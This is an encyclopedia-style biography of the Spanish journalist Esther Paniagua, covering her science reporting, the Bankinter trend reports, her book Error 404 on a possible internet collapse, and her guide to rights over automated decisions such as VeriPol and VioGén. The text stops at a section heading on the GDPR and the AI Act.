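# Esther Paniagua: Spanish science and technology journalist and author of Error 404

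## Training and early career in science journalism, to 2020

Esther Paniagua is a Spanish freelance journalist. She started in science and environmental reporting and moved towards the internet, artificial intelligence (AI) and digital rights. Most readers know her for *Error 404*, a 2021 book in which she argues that a large failure of the internet is a matter of time and that society is not ready for it. She had already included something like that failure in a 2015 report that was otherwise an optimistic forecast.

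### Training and first jobs

Paniagua called her choice of science journalism "quite haphazard" in *Esther Paniagua*, a 2017 interview for the Berlin science conference Falling Walls. While studying journalism at university, she realised that she would need a specialism. She was interested in science and the environment, and thought it important for a society to have a strong scientific culture. She heard about a fellowship for a course in environmental journalism at her university and won a place, then enrolled in a fuller programme covering science, technology, health and the environment. The following summer she got her first internship, on the science section of a national newspaper, and she has worked as a science journalist ever since.

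She does not name the university, the programme or the newspaper, and neither do the profiles that magazines and event organisers have published since. The only firm date comes from WomenAt's *Esther Paniagua*, a profile on a site for women professionals, which dates the start of her independent career to July 2008. A single first-person entry there covers freelance journalism, lecturing, speaking and consulting, so the date marks when she began working for herself, not necessarily when she published her first freelance article. VIAF's *Paniagua, Esther*, an entry in an international catalogue of library records, gives her year of birth as 1986, which would make her 21 or 22 at the time.

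### From science to the digital economy

By 2017 Paniagua was writing for El País and El Mundo, two of Spain's main newspapers, and for their Sunday magazines. She also contributed to National Geographic and the popular-science magazine Muy Interesante. *Esther Paniagua*, a July 2022 profile in Barcelona Metròpolis, also lists the technology site Xataka and the online newspaper El Español. It gives no starting dates for either, so she may have done some of that work after 2020.

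Her subjects had begun to shift well before then. In November 2016 El Mundo ran her interview with Nadya Peek, who researched digital fabrication, the making of objects with computer-controlled tools such as 3D printers and laser cutters, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper put the interview in its economy pages and headlined it with a remark about the end of an era in which factories make the same iPhone for everyone. Peek argued that the technology matters less than who gets to use it.

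The next summer, Paniagua won the Economy category of the 2017 journalism awards given by Vodafone's Spanish foundation. The foundation's announcement, *Esther Paniagua, Javier Armesto, Emilia Pérez, David Page y el servicio 016* (2017), described her as a journalist of "digital economy, innovation, science, health and technology", in that order. Two other reporters won the Science and Technology prize.

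Falling Walls still introduced her as a science journalist that year. In the interview, she was gloomy about science in Spain and fairly critical of her own profession. She cited a survey by FECYT, Spain's public science and technology foundation, in which 40% of people were very interested in science but almost half rated their own scientific education as poor. She said television remained the main source of science news but gave it the least room, while print and especially digital media, with a few exceptions, gave more space to scientific curiosities than to real science. Researchers had long protested about budget cuts and the emigration of talented colleagues, and the media had reported the protests, but the public had not joined them in putting pressure on the government. "I think we may be doing something wrong," she said. The survey does not really show whether the media are at fault,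 since people who are interested in science but feel badly taught could also blame their schools.

When asked for a book, film or song that had changed her outlook, Paniagua chose *What the Bleep Do We Know!?*, a film she disliked. It mixes quantum physics with spirituality, and she preferred to call it a "mockumentary". Many people around her believed it, and some still did. The film's success left her with "a strong need to fight against misinformation, charlatanism and pseudoscience".

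Asked which discoveries would change the world, she listed AI with immunology, genetics, graphene and renewable energy. She had only good things to say about AI, which she said would speed up the use of knowledge, make processes more efficient and expand human capacity. The question invited optimism, so her answer is a poor guide to her whole opinion. She was much more wary in a report she wrote at about the same time.

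### Honours

The Vodafone prize, worth 15,000 euros in each category, recognised her work as a whole rather than a single article. The ten jurors came from most of the big Spanish newsrooms, including El País and El Mundo. Falling Walls made her a press fellow in the same year. By then she was also a Global Shaper, a member of the World Economic Forum's network for young people, but neither Vodafone nor Falling Walls gives the year she joined.

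Falling Walls lists Paniagua as a finalist for the 2017 European Science Writer of the Year award, which is run by the Association of British Science Writers (ABSW). The winner was Hester van Santen of the Dutch newspaper publisher NRC, according to CASW Showcase's *Hester van Santen*. Being a finalist is a distinction, but two other sources overstate it as a title that the ABSW did not give her. DES's *Esther Paniagua* (2022), a speaker profile for a technology fair, describes her as "One of the best science writers in Europe by the ABSW", and WomenAt says she was "honoured as one of Europe's Best Scientific Writers".

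Sources give different years for Paniagua's place among the Top 100 Women Leaders in Spain. Barcelona Metròpolis gives 2019, but thinkSPAIN's *Awards for 'Top 100 Women Leaders in Spain'* (28 April 2021) lists her among the ten winners in the Media category at a ceremony held partly online. El Mirón de Soria's *Top 100 Mujeres Líderes en España* reported that this was the ranking's ninth edition and the first in a hybrid format. Unless she made the list twice, 2021 is the better date. DES gives 2019 for her place on the Forbes España list of the 100 most creative Spaniards in business, which Barcelona Metròpolis mentions without a year.

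### The Bankinter reports

According to Vodafone's announcement, Paniagua also advised GoVup, a Spanish public-policy laboratory; the organisation MujeresTech; and the Bankinter Innovation Foundation, which the bank Bankinter set up. Her most substantial writing of the period was for the foundation's Future Trends Forum, a think tank that brings together some thirty experts from around the world to discuss one trend at a time. She wrote the reports on two of its meetings. Each carries a notice that the opinions are the author's and not the experts', though much of the text consists of what the experts told the forum.

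VIAF lists another title under her name, *Tech4Good*, without a date or publisher. None of the profiles mentions it, and it is unclear what kind of work it is.

The first report came out in spring 2015. Climent and Mallol (2015) covered it as newly published in El Mundo on 22 May, in *Así cambiará tu vida el Big Data en 11 ejemplos prácticos*. Barcelona Metròpolis later gave it a longer title that begins with "Artificial Intelligence", but the title on the cover is about data alone. In *Big data. El poder de los datos*, Paniagua defines big data by the value people get from processing very large collections of data, and treats quantity as secondary. She opens with the physicist Stephen Hawking's prediction that exponential growth would one day bring ten new papers a second in theoretical physics, too many to read. Paniagua answers that Hawking will not need to read them, because some big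 data technology will do it and leave only the results to interpret. She adds that anyone who does not base decisions on data will be left behind.

Much of the report is about how data changes relations between people. Online platforms let citizens report problems to their city government, but they also lead people to expect quick answers, and officials under that pressure may neglect slower, more important problems. Employees gain autonomy and managers lose some authority. Criminal gangs can afford the same tools as the police and can ignore privacy law, while in New York, by her figures, 880 of 49,000 police officers had training in data.

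She then sets out what is still missing, comparing it to the subjects a pupil fails in June and must resit in September. Somebody has to clean the data and put it in context, because a high heart rate during exercise doesn't mean the same thing as a high heart rate on the sofa. People also have to understand the results well enough to act on them. The hardest part is balancing ownership, privacy and security, including deciding who owns the data that governments and police forces collect about a person. Paniagua calls this a conflict of interests that must be resolved but does not say how.

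The summary cites IBM for the big data industry's growth from 3.2 "billones" of dollars in 2010 to about 17 in 2015. A Spanish *billón* is a million million, a thousand times larger than an English billion. The figures make sense only as English billions, so this is probably a translation error. The summary also swaps the revenues of two data companies, Acxiom and Splunk, which the full report gives correctly.

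The report closes with a vision of the future in which governments and companies share data to fight poverty and disease, a worldwide privacy law keeps order, and children analyse data with an app that looks like a game. Then a criminal organisation launches a cyberattack that destroys the web "and with it the internet as we know it". The public becomes cautious for a while, new rules on fraud and identity theft follow, and the golden age resumes. An accompanying timeline places the attack between 2020 and 2025 and attributes it to terrorists. Paniagua presents all this as the experts' forecast and adds that it holds only if they are not far wrong.

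Their predictions have a mixed record. For the years up to 2019, they expected European data protection rules that would set a standard for the world, and in 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. This was fairly easy to predict, since the European Commission had proposed the law in 2012. They also expected equal internet access everywhere on Earth in the same period, which did not happen.

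The second report, *Modelos de negocio disruptivos*, is undated, but it cites sources up to August 2017 and its forecasts start in 2018. Its tone is different. Paniagua tries to separate substance from hype in talk of "disruption", the claim that a new product or company overturns an established industry. She quotes the science journalist Antonio Martínez Ron, who says "disruptive" is now used in technology the way "quantum" is used in pseudoscience, to make a lie sound sophisticated. She had made the same complaint about the film, and here she applies it to business. She lists unemployment, insecure work, tax evasion, the copying of human prejudice and "algorithmic dictatorship" among the harms of the new technologies, and considers them all avoidable or correctable.

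In an earlier interview for El Mundo, Peek told Paniagua that anyone can now manufacture what they need. Paniagua later repeated the claim but added that it was not entirely true, because many people have no workshop nearby and no training in design or programming.

AI gets the closest attention. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, told the forum that AI was going through a period of hype, fed partly by real progress and partly by science fiction. He worried about biased algorithms, the loss of privacy and the habit of handing decisions to software. The examples came from the American news organisation ProPublica, which reported that residents of minority neighbourhoods paid more for car insurance than residents of white areas with the same level of risk, and that software systematically gave Black people higher scores for criminal risk.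 Both are automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person that software makes or strongly shapes.

Gregory La Blanc, who teaches finance and law at Berkeley, objected that critics should compare a biased algorithm with its alternative, a biased human. He argued that software that uses more data and learns from its errors is less likely to keep an unjustified prejudice. This argument assumes that the software finds out when it is wrong. But a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid, and if police look harder at people with high risk scores, the resulting arrests will seem to confirm the scores. Paniagua does not answer La Blanc directly, but she later says it is obvious by now that learning algorithms absorb human prejudice. She cites a 2017 study in Science on prejudice in language, and an image-recognition system that tended to associate kitchens with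 women.

She turns to Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at the Oxford Internet Institute, for a remedy. Wachter wanted the law to require that AI systems explain their results and be open to audit, and that the final decision never rest with the machine. Paniagua would often return to a similar idea, which campaigners call algorithmic transparency: the duty to tell people that such software is in use, what it is for and how it reaches its results.

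She reports that GoVup, the laboratory she was advising that same summer, recommended measures including a minimum wage and basic social protection for people who work through digital platforms such as Uber.

Paniagua's writing on security drew on news from the summer of 2017. On 12 May, an attack hit the internal network of Telefónica, the largest Spanish telecoms company, and organisations around the world. Paniagua puts the number of infected computers at 60,000, in more than 180 countries. In July, a flaw in LexNET, the Spanish justice ministry's system for exchanging court documents, left thousands of files open to view. The forum's forecasts for 2018 to 2023 include a cyberattack on industry that spreads like a pandemic, and another with consequences comparable to those of 11 September 2001. The forum gives no mechanism or probability for either, and they deserve about as much weight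 as its prediction, on the same page, that retina scans will replace passports.

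## Error 404, the 2021 book on a possible collapse of the internet

A ruinous cyberattack was one of many forecasts in the Bankinter reports, and in the 2015 version the golden age resumed soon afterwards. Paniagua made that kind of event the starting point of *Error 404: ¿Preparados para un mundo sin internet?* ("Ready for a world without internet?"), a 345-page essay that Debate published in Madrid in 2021. The question in the title refers to an internet blackout, a failure that cuts service across a large area or worldwide, whether by accident, attack or government order. Much of the book, however, is about the harm the internet does while it is working.

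### Forster, Dennett and a friend's idea

*Error 404* begins with "The Machine Stops", a story E. M. Forster published in 1909. In it, people live alone in underground cells, and a Machine feeds them and handles all their communication with one another. They have thousands of acquaintances but no close relationships, and they treat any complaint about the Machine as blasphemy. In Paniagua's view, today's Machine is the internet, together with big data and the software that people call AI (wrongly, she thinks), and it too could stop.

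Error 404 grew out of a conversation in 2014, when the American philosopher Daniel Dennett told the Spanish journalist Toni García that the internet would fall and that waves of panic would follow. García, a friend of Paniagua's, writes books about food and cinema and has little enthusiasm for technology, so the project went no further at first. Paniagua had not planned to write a book either until García told her about the conversation. She researched the hypothesis and decided it was sound. The pandemic then made everyone more dependent on the internet and gave her an example of a disaster that people had ignored warnings about. She concluded that the internet was certain to fail at some point.

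In El País, García (2014) had reported the warning Dennett gave at the TED conference. Dennett told the audience that the only hope was to survive the first 48 hours, which would take a "lifeboat". By this he meant the clubs, congregations and neighbours that people could count on before the internet weakened those ties. He said any expert would agree that a collapse was a matter of time, but allowed a 20% chance that he was wrong.

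Dennett was more tentative in an earlier essay for Edge, *Living Without The Internet For A Couple Of Weeks*, which called the network so decentralised and redundant that it was "almost invulnerable", though not perfect. He proposed nationwide drills for a long blackout, but had "scant confidence" in his own hunches about what would go wrong, and ended by asking whether there were any experts on the topic. At about the same time, Hillis (2013) argued in *The Internet could crash. We need a Plan B* that nobody had designed the internet to grow so large, and asked for a parallel system to fall back on.

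Paniagua eventually spoke with Dennett herself about a collapse, which evidently still worried him. The magazine Ethic published her article after the philosopher's death, which The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024) places in April 2024. The headline quotes a remark about connectivity: "If you cut it off, it's as if you couldn't breathe."

### How the network could fail

Paniagua begins her argument by listing the internet's weak points. One is the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns names such as elpais.com into the numeric addresses computers use. In *Error 404: ¿Preparados para un mundo sin internet?*, a review in a University of Jaén journal, Vargas Portillo writes that Paniagua compares the DNS to the addresses a postal service relies on. The DNS was not designed for everything it now supports, and it is open to attack. As examples, Paniagua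 cites a period when Spain's ".es" addresses were unreachable and a day when all of Sweden was.

Another weak point is the protocol that directs traffic between networks. In a BBC interview that the technology site Menos Fios summarised, Paniagua recalled the hackers who testified to the US Senate in 1998 that they could bring down the entire network in 30 minutes. She accepts that security has changed since then, but thinks attacks have improved too.

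Most internet traffic between continents runs through fibre-optic cables on the seabed, and damage to a few of them can isolate a country. Paniagua cited Yemen, which lost its connection in 2020, and Tonga, which lost its connection after a volcanic eruption in 2022. A severe solar storm could do much more damage. The book cites reports by the US National Research Council that estimate such a storm could cost up to two trillion dollars, with recovery taking up to ten years, though these figures cover all the storm's effects and not the loss of the internet alone.

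The most persuasive item on the list is ordinary mistakes at very large companies. On 8 June 2021, while Paniagua was writing, a software error at the cloud company Fastly took down thousands of sites for about an hour, including Amazon, Spotify, El País and the New York Times. A few months earlier, a server problem at Amazon Web Services had stopped websites, vacuum cleaners and doorbells. In December 2020 Google's login tools ran out of storage space, and for 45 minutes nearly every Google service except search was unavailable, along with the company's thermostats, lights and smoke detectors. Paniagua concludes that much of the internet is easy to black out, even by accident, because so few companies run its services. By her account, almost all websites sit on the servers of four corporations.

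This is her best answer to Dennett's remark about invulnerability. The network of cables and routes is decentralised and can send traffic around a break. The services that run on it are much less decentralised, and if a site's only host goes down, there is no other route to it. But these incidents fall far short of a worldwide collapse. Engineers could fix Fastly in an hour and Google in less because the rest of the internet was still working. A lasting global blackout would need many such failures at once, or one that also disabled the means of repair. "When, not if" is very likely to be right about smaller outages, but it is hard to test for a global collapse because Paniagua gives no date, so a year without one doesn't contradict her prediction.

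### The fourteen guardians

Publicity for the book emphasized a small group of people said to guard the internet. The notice for one presentation, CASA SEAT's *Ready for a world without the Internet?*, said Paniagua would reveal "who holds the keys to the Internet". Menos Fios reported that just 14 people control the DNS, and that they meet twice a year and hold its digital and physical keys. The 14 people exist, but their keys have a narrower function than the report suggests.

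The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which coordinates the top level of the DNS, publishes their names in *Trusted Community Representatives*. The 14 "cryptographic officers", seven for each of two secure sites, come from countries including Chile, Sweden, Tanzania and Sri Lanka. Seven more people hold shares of a recovery key, and a dozen others are in reserve. IANA does not accept anyone directly affiliated with the organisations that run the process.

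They help to protect DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that lets a computer looking up a name check that nobody has forged the answer. Each level of the directory authenticates the level below, and a single key authenticates the top. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) calls this root key the "global trust anchor for DNSSEC". The key is used to prove that entries are genuine, but it doesn't store the directory, answer look-ups or carry traffic.

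The root key stays inside tamper-resistant devices, and no officer takes it home. The devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect interference, as one of the community representatives explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). To activate a device, officers need three of its seven smart cards, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. Staff keep the devices and the credentials in separate safes at the site, and they try to have at least four officers present in case one cannot finish. The officers also serve as witnesses, so that the wider internet community can trust that the staff followed the script. IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs, according to its *DNSSEC Information*.

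At each ceremony, the participants sign the keys for the next calendar quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), so there are about four ceremonies a year. If the ceremonies are split equally between the two sites, each group of seven meets twice a year, which probably explains the figure in the BBC interview.

If a ceremony failed, the internet would keep working at first because the signatures from the previous one would still be valid. The organisers would have some weeks to bring in other officers or use the other site. If the old signatures expired before new ones were made, computers that check DNSSEC would begin to reject the directory's answers, and their users would soon be unable to reach sites by name. That would be a very serious outage, but computers that skip the check would still work as before, as would the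 cables and routers. A thief who somehow obtained the root key could make forged entries look genuine, which would be useful for fraud and spying, but could not use it to switch the network off. "Guardians" is a fair word for people who help to prevent forgery, but it is misleading if it suggests that 14 people control the internet.

### From blackout to panic

Whatever the cause, Paniagua expects an internet blackout to disrupt more than online activity. In the BBC interview, she described a domino effect that would reach even services with no connection to the network. People carry less cash than they used to, so they could buy little if card payments failed. Companies, hospitals and pharmacies would struggle to operate, and shortages could follow. Vargas Portillo describes the result as close to a complete power cut and adds that the longer a service is down, the longer it takes to recover.

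The claim about 48 hours has at least three versions. Dennett expected American life to fall apart within hours and treated the first 48 hours as the period to survive. Paniagua said in the interview that, according to intelligence specialists, panic would begin 48 hours after the blackout. Vargas Portillo writes that society would have 48 hours before anarchy. Dennett's version has the worst over by the third day, when it would just be starting in the other two. None of the three accounts names a specialist or a study behind the number, so it is best read as a rule of thumb.

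The book's own example of Kashmir is a difficult case for the claim that losing the internet would lead to anarchy within 48 hours. Indian authorities cut off the region's internet in 2019, and it stayed offline for about seven months. People could not communicate or pay certain bills, roads were closed and the economic losses were enormous, but Vargas Portillo observes that the consequences do not seem to have been so extreme. Kashmir shows that a society can lose the internet for far longer than that without descending into anarchy, although it is not a model of a worldwide blackout, because the rest of India still had a working network and could send supplies.

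Deliberate blackouts like this one are the best documented of the failures Paniagua describes, and they have become more common since the book came out. Access Now and the #KeepItOn coalition counted at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, their highest annual count, according to TeleSemana's *Vodafone propone un marco de control para limitar los apagones de Internet* (2026). Some affected only a single social network, but the hours of total blackout rose by 47% in a year. Vodafone estimates that restrictions affected about 800 million people and cost the world economy nearly 20 billion dollars. A separate tracker, the Internet Society's *Apagones de Internet*, has recorded 935 shutdowns since 2018.

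### The Iberian power cut of 2025

On 28 April 2025 most of Spain and Portugal lost electricity, in some places for up to ten hours. The power failed first and took much of the internet down with it, the reverse of the order in Paniagua's scenario. The blackout is still a useful test of how the network behaves under stress.

Cloudflare's *How the April 28, 2025, power outage in Portugal and Spain* (2025) reported that within five hours traffic had fallen to about 90% below the previous week's level in Portugal and 80% below it in Spain. The company was counting requests from users, most of whom had no electricity for their routers. Oliver Hohlfeld, in *When the Lights Went Out*, an article for the Internet Society, describes a peer-reviewed study of four of the peninsula's largest internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another. Traffic there fell by between 33% and 70%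 within minutes but then settled at roughly the level of an ordinary night, as generators and batteries kept the core of the network running.

Hours later, backup diesel generators began to fail at one major data centre, and parts of the building lost power. Nobody had reported this before the study. The outage disturbed global routing, the process by which networks find paths to each other, more than the loss of electricity across two countries had. Monitors around the world recorded the instability.

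The data centre is good evidence for Paniagua's point about concentration. One building did more damage to global routing than a grid failure across the peninsula, because many networks depended on that building. There was also some evidence of a domino effect across borders. Cloudflare saw traffic from the Moroccan operator Orange fall sharply 90 minutes after the power cut and later stop altogether, and the operator blamed the events in Spain and Portugal.

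But the study is evidence against the idea that the internet as a whole is fragile. The core survived one of the worst power failures in recent European history, and Hohlfeld concludes that it can be more resilient than many people assume. Daily life also did not depend on the internet in quite the way the book suggests. According to an article in Fundación Telefónica's magazine Telos, WhatsApp and telephones still worked in many places, while traffic lights, trains, the metro and lifts did not. Some people spent the night in stations and others walked long distances home. Those were mainly effects of losing electricity, and an internet blackout without a power cut would look different. The power came back much too soon to test the 48-hour claim, and the weather was mild.

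Later outages also fit the argument about mistakes better than the one about collapse. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare failed for about 25 minutes, which it traced to a configuration change its staff had made in response to a security flaw. In November 2026, Microsoft's Teams and Outlook went down. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Un error oculto desde julio desató el gran apagón de Microsoft*, reported that Microsoft had preliminarily traced the outage to a fault hidden since July, made worse by defective internal connections and servers that could not handle the traffic.

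That month's failures, which also hit Apple, American airports and supermarkets, caused a kind of panic that Dennett did not describe. Milmo, Gupta and Down (2026), in *Ciberataques, el boom de la IA y teorías de la conspiración*, found people convinced that the world's communications were under attack, encouraged by theories on social networks that were still working.

### The harms of a working internet

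Disinformation is part of the second half of Paniagua's argument. According to Vargas Portillo, she fears a great blackout less than a world without democratic values, in which people live under extreme surveillance and do not own the data they produce. Her introduction lists crime, phone addiction, manipulation, hatred and polarisation on social networks, censorship, insecure work through apps, and the environmental harm caused by digital technology.

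One of her examples extends her earlier writing for Bankinter about software that picks up human prejudice. A recruitment system that learns from the records of a mostly male occupation may count being a man in a candidate's favour. She also discusses videoconferencing tools such as Teams and Zoom, which can collect data on how people behave at work. She believes this gives the companies a power to manipulate that not even governments have.

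Dependence, mostly on the same few companies, loosely links the book's two halves. All these problems would exist even if the internet never failed, and curing disinformation would not protect any cables. Paniagua says in the introduction that the causes and consequences of dependence mattered more to her than the collapse itself, so readers interested mainly in the blackout will find the book broader and less focused than its title suggests.

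Paniagua insists that the book is not a dystopia. She argues that journalists should offer possible solutions as well as expose problems, and she considers this problem closer in difficulty to sending people to the Moon than to travelling faster than light. Fundación Bankinter's *From digital users to responsible and aware citizens* groups her remedies into four levels. Individuals need critical thinking from childhood and basic security skills, which growing up with technology does not provide. Citizens can build free and open alternatives together. Governments should agree on common rules for the largest technology companies, and could create a digital trade zone open only to those that respect enforceable standards on privacy, discrimination and human rights. Companies should look after workers, customers and society as well as shareholders.

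The trade zone is the most concrete of these proposals because it gives companies a commercial reason to comply, which asking them to care about society does not. The four levels are mainly a programme for a better internet, with only a brief mention of cybersecurity. They do little to help a hospital or a shop work without a connection, the problem that Dennett's drills and lifeboats were meant to address.

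### Editions and reception

According to Paniagua's profile, *Error 404* has six translations. Independent records confirm at least two, the German and the Italian. VIAF lists the German edition, whose subtitle refers to the failure of the internet and its consequences for the world, and the publisher Einaudi released the Italian one.

Broadcasters covered the blackout more than the rest of the book. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, ran a video report of under five minutes, *Internet blackout* (2022), subtitled "The looming threat of collapse", though its summary also mentions the dark side of cyberspace. In Menos Fios's account of the BBC interview, Paniagua predicts that the internet will go down and that "waves of worldwide panic" will follow. Her prediction is almost word for word what Dennett told García in 2014, and she may well have been quoting him.

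Paniagua spoke at several Hay Festival events. In Medellín, she and Diego Agudelo discussed subjects including past network failures and how to reverse the internet's "self-destruction" (Hay Festival, *Esther Paniagua in conversation with Diego Agudelo*, 2023). In Cartagena, Colombia, she appeared with Inés Santaeulalia (Hay Festival, *Esther Paniagua in conversation with Inés Santaeulalia*, 2023) and, at the city's university, with Nelson Jiménez (Hay Festival, *Esther Paniagua in conversation with Nelson Jiménez*). At another Hay Festival event she spoke with Miguel Aguilar, who manages her publisher, Debate. Toni García moderated her event at CASA SEAT.

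Vargas Portillo, who teaches at ESIC University, had no such connection. She found the book easy to read and instructive, and recommended it to anyone who wants to understand the internet's dangers. Her review is mostly summary, and she repeats the claims about the 48 hours and the 14 guardians without questioning them.

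## Work on artificial intelligence and digital rights since 2022

In *Error 404*, Paniagua described several harms, including software that judges people. In June 2025 she made such software the sole subject of a practical guide for the Spanish communications firm Prodigioso Volcán. Between the two she wrote columns, interviewed officials and philosophers, and taught, though much of that work is hard to date.

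### Columns, interviews and teaching

In March 2022, DES introduced Paniagua as a columnist for the newspapers El País and El Español and the magazine TintaLibre. It also listed her as a lecturer on AI, cybersecurity and investigative journalism at institutions including Universidad Rey Juan Carlos, a public university in Madrid, and the Instituto de Inteligencia Artificial. According to Barcelona Metròpolis' *Retrat d'Esther Paniagua*, last updated in July 2022, she taught on the institute's executive master's degree in AI. Neither profile gives start or end dates for her teaching posts.

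Paniagua writes in her WomenAt entry that she speaks at and hosts events, advises think tanks, companies and public institutions, and often sits on juries for prizes in journalism, entrepreneurship, science and technology. She doesn't name any clients or prizes. The entry mentions *Error 404*, so she must have updated it after the book came out, but it is undated and doesn't confirm that she held any of these roles in 2025 or 2026. The guide shows that she was still taking commissions in mid-2025.

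In an article for Barcelona Metròpolis about people who struggle with digital banking, Paniagua argues that the elderly are among the worst affected but not the only ones. "When robots didn't take our jobs", also for Barcelona Metròpolis, looks at how the automation accelerated by the pandemic has affected workers.

For the magazine Ethic, Paniagua interviewed Gabriela Ramos, who was in charge of social and human sciences at Unesco, and Roman Krznaric, a philosopher at an Oxford research centre on human flourishing. The first interview's headline quotes Ramos calling ethics "the compass we need to recover", and the second's quotes Krznaric on society's need to trust its information. These quotes are a better guide to the subjects Paniagua wanted to ask about than to her own views. She also wrote for Ethic about smartphone addiction and the transition to clean energy, the latter a return to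 the environmental reporting she had trained for.

### Three rights and a refused mortgage

Paniagua (2025) states her own position most clearly in the guide *Manual de defensa algorítmica*. It begins with people who did not get a job, a mortgage or a public benefit and never learned that a predictive model had assessed them. The model may have been right, she writes, but they have no way of finding out. She lists other decisions in Spain that already involve algorithms, including who gets priority for a medical test and which students get the university place they want. In response, she proposes the rights to know, to understand and to act.

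The right to know comes first, and Paniagua calls it a "pre-right" because people cannot question a system they don't know about. It covers whether an automated system is involved, what it is for, who runs it and who is responsible for it. It also covers what personal data the system uses, where the data came from, how long the organisation keeps it and who else receives it. Paniagua adds the system's wider effects, such as discrimination and electricity and water use, though she admits that information on the environmental impact is scarce and mostly estimates.

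Next is the right to understand, which Prodigioso Volcán had promoted before applying it to AI, as part of a campaign for plain language in contracts, official letters and privacy policies. For an automated decision, it means an explanation, in terms an ordinary person can follow, of how the system works, how it reached the result and where its predictions are unreliable. Paniagua distinguishes two technical requirements, explainability and interpretability. Explainability means that a model's result can be traced to reasons, including the factors that contributed to it. Interpretability means that the model's workings and results can be presented in terms people understand, and it includes checking that the system behaves as expected.

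The right to act lets a person use that knowledge to ask for a correction, which for Paniagua includes preventing the same error from happening again and may include compensation. They can also ask for a human to review the decision or for outsiders to audit the system, and press for changes in the rules.

Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage. The applicant asks whether software scored the application and what data it used, and learns that it did, using data that included a record of unpaid debts. The applicant then asks which factors weighed most, and the bank says the decisive one was a debt from three years ago. If that debt belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant can have the record corrected and ask a member of staff to review the application. The applicant needed the first answer to know what to ask next, and might have spent weeks disputing the wrong thing without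 the second. An audit would help find faults that a single refusal can't reveal, such as a model that marks down everyone from a certain neighbourhood.

The three rights would not always change the outcome. If the debt is real, the applicant would get a clear explanation but still be refused the mortgage. Review by a member of staff also adds very little if that person always agrees with the score.

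### VeriPol and VioGén

Paniagua supports the guide with a series of "battles won", four of them Spanish. The first concerns VeriPol, which Spain's interior ministry presented in 2018 as a way to detect false reports of robbery and theft from their wording. Researchers at the University of Valencia found serious faults in the method. The developers had trained the system on only about 1,000 reports and had assumed that more than half of all reports were false. It also analysed text written by police officers rather than the complainants' own words, so it may have been detecting officers' writing habits as much as complainants' honesty.

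A program can look reliable in development and do badly in a police station if false reports are rarer than its developers assumed. In a hypothetical example, police receive 1,000 reports, of which 50 are false, and the software classifies nine out of ten correctly. It catches 45 of the false reports but also flags 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the people under suspicion have told the truth. If half the reports were false, as the developers assumed, only a tenth of the flagged ones would be honest.

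VeriPol remained in use until 2024. Paniagua credits its withdrawal to years of requests for information from academics and civil society, and to media pressure. The ministry's stated reason was that the results had no legal validity in court.

The second case, VioGén, is much more serious. The interior ministry launched it in 2007 to estimate the risk that a victim of gender violence will suffer further abuse, and the score helps determine what protection the police give. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, spent years offering the ministry a free and confidential audit. It eventually carried one out with Fundación Ana Bella, without the ministry. By Paniagua's account, the audit found that 45% of risk assessments carried the label "no valorada" ("not assessed"), with "evident consequences" for 71 women murdered between 2007 and 2021 who had reported abuse and had not received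 adequate protection.

The two figures do not establish the link she makes between them, because the first is a share of all assessments and the second is a number of deaths. To connect them, a reader would need to know how many of the 71 women had that label and how their risk compared with that of women who received a higher score. If most of the 71 were rated "low" or "medium", the main problem would be with those ratings instead.

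Paniagua's name for the label, "not assessed", is also misleading because it suggests that the police never did an assessment. The ministry's term was "no apreciado", meaning that they had done one and detected no risk. She seems to understand this, since she explains that the new version of VioGén drops the category so that no woman who has reported abuse counts as free of risk. The distinction matters because a missing assessment would be a failure by the police, while a wrong one suggests a problem with the questionnaire or the model.

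The other faults she reports do support that conclusion. Eticas found that VioGén tended to give low scores, that nobody could adapt the questionnaire to a woman's circumstances, and that police did not correct the algorithm's decisions. The last finding is a warning about relying on human review, because police could already overrule the system.

The redesigned VioGén has four levels of risk, from low to extreme. Paniagua writes that the redesign began in 2025, after the audit and an article in the New York Times. But according to her own references, the government presented the changes, which it called improvements, on 15 January 2025, so the work must have started earlier, and the article she cites appeared two days after the presentation. She probably meant the newspaper's longer investigation, published in July 2024. Removing the bottom level ensures that every woman who reports abuse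 is recognised as being at some risk, but it won't make the predictions more accurate, and a woman whom the old system would have wrongly cleared may now be wrongly rated "low".

### Delivery riders and online exams

The third Spanish case is about work at companies such as Glovo, Deliveroo and Uber Eats, which use algorithms to assign orders, rate riders and manage shifts and pay. Riders had no explanation of these decisions and no way to challenge them. The Rider Law of 2021 requires companies to disclose the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to a job. Paniagua regards this as the first algorithmic transparency requirement in Europe. She sometimes describes it as a right of the workers themselves, but the information goes to works councils, which represent staff inside a company. A rider whose orders suddenly stop therefore has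 to go through the council, and a rider at a company without one may get nothing from the law.

She also mentions a similar rule, the 2024 directive on platform work. The European Parliament and the member states adopted it, though she says the European Commission approved it. The deadline for writing it into national law was 2 December 2026.

The last of the four began during the pandemic, when several Spanish universities used AI to monitor students sitting exams at home. The systems recognised faces, tracked movement and analysed behaviour for signs of cheating. Students complained of discrimination, false accusations and secrecy about how the systems worked. Several universities dropped or changed them after Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, reminded the universities that such monitoring must be necessary and proportionate. In 2025 the agency penalised the Universitat Internacional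 de Valencia for making the monitoring compulsory, finding that it had no valid legal basis under the GDPR for processing students' biometric data.

Of the four, this comes closest to the sequence in the guide. The people affected knew that software was watching them, they objected, and a regulator with the power to punish took up the matter. It helped that students could easily notice a camera pointed at their faces, whereas someone applying for a mortgage has no such clue that software is involved.

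Paniagua's main foreign example is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. In 2020 a court ruled it unlawful because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. She writes that the court criticised the system's secrecy and the fact that people affected by it could not defend themselves.

### What the GDPR and the AI Act require

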